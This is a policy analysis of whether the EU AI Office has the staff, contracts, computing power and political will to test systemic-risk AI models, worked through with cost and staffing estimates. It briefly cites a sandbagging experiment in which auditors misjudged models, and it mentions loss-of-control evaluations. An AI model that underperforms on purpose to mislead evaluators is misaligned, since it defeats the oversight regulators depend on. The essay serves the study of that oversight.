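Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that observers expected tens of models to pass the compute threshold within months. Suppose 20 new systemic-risk models reach the EU market in a year. If five evaluators spend the Code's 20 business days on each of the four named risks, one full evaluation takes 400 person-days, or 80 person-weeks. Testing all 20 models would take 1,600 person-weeks. At 44 working weeks a year, that would occupy 36 people full-time, the entire safety unit by Stan's count.

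The auditors in the sandbagging experiment had only six person-weeks to examine five models, and misjudged most of them, so 80 person-weeks may not be excessive. The Office could save time by testing for only one risk, which would take 20 person-weeks by the same calculation. If it doubted only A's claim about pathogens, it would not need to repeat A's tests for manipulation.

The unit also has to read what providers send. If it received 40 new or updated Model Reports a year, and two people spent three weeks on each, reading them would occupy five or six people. Five full evaluations would occupy another nine. About 20 people would be left for incident reports, technical guidance, information requests and any formal proceedings. On these assumptions, the present unit could manage about five full evaluations a year but could not test every model.

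Testing only some models can still influence companies if they don't know which model will be tested next. If the Office picked five of the 20 models at random, a company with three of them would have about a 60% chance of facing at least one evaluation. The Office could not choose purely at random, because it must give reasons when it demands access. But it could vary the risks and companies it examines enough to make its choices hard to predict.

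An average also doesn't show shortages of particular skills. A network security specialist cannot replace a virologist, and Virkkunen's description of the unit suggests it is strongest in cybersecurity. Two urgent biological cases at once could overwhelm the unit's few biology specialists while colleagues working on other risks had time to spare.

The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. According to Christoph, the think tank found the Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate for enforcement. With 40 more people, the safety and compliance units would have 111 staff, 49 short of that minimum, and not everyone in those units works on these models.

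Whether the Commission needs 160 people depends mostly on how much it wants to verify for itself. Full evaluations of 40 models a year would occupy about 73 people and leave 87 for everything else, so 160 is reasonable if the Commission wants to test nearly every new model. It could manage with fewer if it examined only five or ten. But the missing 49 people would cost only about €7.4 million a year, at €150,000 each including overheads, while the largest possible fine on A would be €1.2 billion.

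Large platforms pay the Commission a yearly fee for their own supervision under the Digital Services Act, but the AI Act contains no such fee for model providers. The Commission planned to fund the extra posts for the Omnibus from the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's spending programme for digital technology, which leaves less money for the programme's other uses. A compulsory fee would be better, as long as providers had no say over its amount or which evaluations it funded.

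### Testing contracts and computing power

The Office can also buy expertise. In 2025 it announced a tender worth €9.08 million for help with monitoring compliance and assessing risks. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* lists its six lots:

1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
2. cyber offence;
3. loss of control;
4. harmful manipulation;
5. sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI;
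6. software and infrastructure for testing AI agents on many different benchmarks.

The whole sum would pay for about 15 full evaluations at €600,000 each, the earlier estimate for evaluators' fees. But the contracts have to cover much more than testing. Each of the first five lots includes workshops on how harm could occur, new evaluation tools, a standard procedure and reporting template for risk assessment, and continuous monitoring. This is a sensible way to start, because the Office can use a good tool on every company's models, but it will still need people to adapt the tool to each model and interpret the results.

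METR's contract to advise the Office on loss of control covers the same subject as the third lot. It gives the Office access to some of the most experienced evaluators. But it would be awkward if the Office later doubted a company's risk report that METR had already reviewed, because METR would be advising on its own judgement.

Computing power is a smaller problem for ordinary tests. According to the Commission's slides on the Omnibus, assessing general-purpose AI requires large clusters of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. A's model, at 800 gigabytes, would need at least ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and probably 16 to leave room for its calculations. At €2 per chip-hour, running 16 chips continuously for four weeks would cost about €21,500.

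Deeper checks cost much more. Repeating parts of A's training run and scanning all its training data would together cost about €4.5 million, half the value of the tender. The Office could afford this in a case with strong evidence of deception, but not for routine inspections.

### Help from outside the Office

The Scientific Panel's 60 experts outnumber the safety unit, but they are advisers with other jobs. If each gave the Office ten working days a year, they would provide 120 person-weeks, enough for one and a half full evaluations. The panel can contribute more by telling the Office which claims to doubt and which tests would settle them. According to Uuk, its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, have met the AI Board and the Act's Advisory Forum to discuss how the three bodies can work together.

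The Office also has a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford. The European Commission announced his appointment when enforcement began in August 2026, well over a year after applications closed in December 2024. His duties include innovation and the adoption of AI as well as model testing and evaluation, and one adviser cannot do the work of a missing team.

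ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, and its tests of frontier models can show how useful the models are to attackers. Its expertise is in cybersecurity, so it can't tell the Office whether a model helps someone grow a virus. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, can help work out what benchmarks reveal about systemic risks. This helps the Office interpret a provider's scores, but someone still has to check that the provider obtained them honestly.

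Other governments' institutes could fill some of the gaps. The EU belongs to an international network that includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. Christoph says the network is developing shared approaches to evaluation methods and documentation. The UK institute has many of the testers that the AI Office lacks, but it doesn't have the Office's legal power to demand access. A joint evaluation would be an obvious way to combine those testers with that power, but the Commission must protect A's trade secrets and would need a clear legal basis for sharing them with a foreign government.

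The Commission has less reason to count on help from Washington. Euronews' *Washington's AI safety watchdog left leaderless* (2026) reports that the US government's AI safety centre had no leader in November 2026 and was moving closer to the White House. The most important providers are American, so a White House opposed to EU regulation could refuse to share the centre's information about them.

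### Pay, nationality and the shortage of evaluators

In 2025 the AI Office advertised jobs with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. Transformer reports that technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. The Office can't match this, and rigid EU pay scales make it hard to pay more for the few candidates it needs most. It has still attracted some good people, including a researcher from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, a former Google employee, and an evaluator from the UK institute. Some people will accept much lower pay for the chance to influence how governments control a dangerous technology.

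The other obstacles would be easier to remove. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Commission staff must be EU citizens, and the Commission faces informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. The UK institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles and pay them more than ordinary civil servants. At least two AI Office employees moved there in 2025. The Commission could help a great deal by deciding on applications within a few weeks and choosing specialists purely for their skills.

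The Office can partly get around the citizenship rule by hiring contractors, but Christoph says the pool of evaluators qualified to assess frontier models is even smaller than the Office's own staff. AI companies, outside evaluators and notified bodies all want the same people. National authorities want them too, although Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who helped to draft the Act, has called most member states "almost broke", according to the Future of Life Institute.

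The rules on appointing independent experts shrink the pool further. Suppose 50 people in the world could lead a rigorous biological evaluation, and 30 of them have worked for a frontier developer in the past year. If the Commission excluded those 30 and half of the other 20 could not leave their regular jobs, it would have ten people to choose from. The existing rules would allow it to appoint some of the 30, but their findings would then be easier for A to challenge in court or for the public to distrust.

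The best long-term solution is for the Office to train its own evaluators. A young biologist who spent two years repeating AI companies' experiments would become a specialist without ever working for one of them. The companies would try to hire her afterwards, so the Office would need to keep training replacements.

### Critics and the Commission's reply

Voss, who belongs to the same centre-right group as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, has been warning about staffing since before the rules for models applied. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024) called the AI Office "massively understaffed", with about 85 people, only around 30 of whom were working on implementing the Act. He wanted the compliance and safety units to have more than 200 people by the end of 2025, but they had 71 in July 2026.

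After the hacking incidents of 2026, Voss accused the Commission more broadly of failing to keep pace with AI and said its working methods did not suit such a fast-changing field. Enforcement, he said, was "not on the level" he would like. This is fair criticism of an office that takes months to hire an engineer while companies release new models every few months. But more staff would not make a model's behaviour easier to predict, and they would not remove the duty to consult the AI Board or the provider's right to respond to an accusation.

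In their open letter of November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked the heads of government in the European Council to ensure that the EU can check compute claims and verify the evaluation results that providers declare. Two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell supported the letter. The three organisations also want the EU to back an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed, and argue that their measures would benefit European companies.

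Verifying declarations of compute would take far less work and money than verifying test results. Two engineers might need two weeks for each model to compare the provider's chip logs, electricity bills and training records. Checking 20 models would therefore take 80 person-weeks, no more than one full evaluation, so the Office could begin with the staff it has. Repeating A's experiment on pathogens with eighty people in each group would mean recruiting and supervising 160 volunteers. Paying each of them €300 a day for five days would cost €240,000.

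The Commission says the law is strong enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of large fines or bans, according to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). By August 2026, the AI Office had a Scientific Panel, a scientific adviser and channels for complaints and whistleblowers. It prefers to begin with dialogue, which saves staff time when a company is honest and well organised. But each vague answer from an evasive company creates more work, and the Office needs enough technical knowledge to notice that the answer is vague.

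Commission spokesman Regnier went further in September, saying that companies had to prove their services were safe for citizens in order to operate in the EU, according to The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*. This is a good principle, but it overstates what the Act requires, since A can start selling its model before the Commission has accepted any proof. Even if companies had to prove safety first, staff would still be needed to judge the proof.

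### Political limits

The Commission could have enough evaluators and still decide not to act on their findings. It decides whether to fine American AI companies, and it also negotiates with the US government over trade. In its December 2025 slides, the Commission said that its new powers over AI systems did not require turning the AI Office into a separate agency, and that the Office did not have to meet the same independence requirements as national market surveillance authorities.

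An executive order from the Trump administration threatened tariffs against countries that fine American technology companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. The newsletter also mentions reports that US diplomats pressed the Commission over the Code of Practice while experts were drafting it. President Trump has dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax", and his administration opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation.

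American pressure has not stopped the Commission from penalising American companies under other laws. McNeil reports that the Commission fined large technology firms billions of euros in the last week of July 2026. But it has enforced its competition rules for decades, while the first fine under the AI Act's rules for models would rest on provisions that no court has interpreted. The Commission may hesitate for legal as well as political reasons. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which may make Washington more open to an agreement on AI, but the president who threatened the tariffs is still in office.

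Worries about competitiveness come from within the EU. According to the New York Times, von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided by late September whether to step up regulation, partly because of the economic cost if other countries did not follow. The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter to EU leaders published in October by a group of European entrepreneurs and scientists, lists "Simplification over Suffocation" as the first of its five priorities. Leaders who accept that argument may see a larger AI Office as part of the problem, even though the EU could simplify rules for small firms and still test a few frontier models thoroughly.

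According to the same letter, governments are now negotiating the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. Pour Demain's target of 160 staff falls within that period, so the negotiations will affect whether the Commission can reach it. If governments refuse the money, the Office will lack the means to test many models.

The Commission's willingness to act is easier to judge from steps that need few staff. A handful of officials could publish the dates of incident reports or ask the AI Board for an opinion on a proposed evaluation, so a shortage of evaluators would be a poor excuse for delaying these steps by months. The absence of a completed evaluation after four months could reflect either unwillingness or too few staff, because a serious evaluation might occupy a fifth of the safety unit for over two months.
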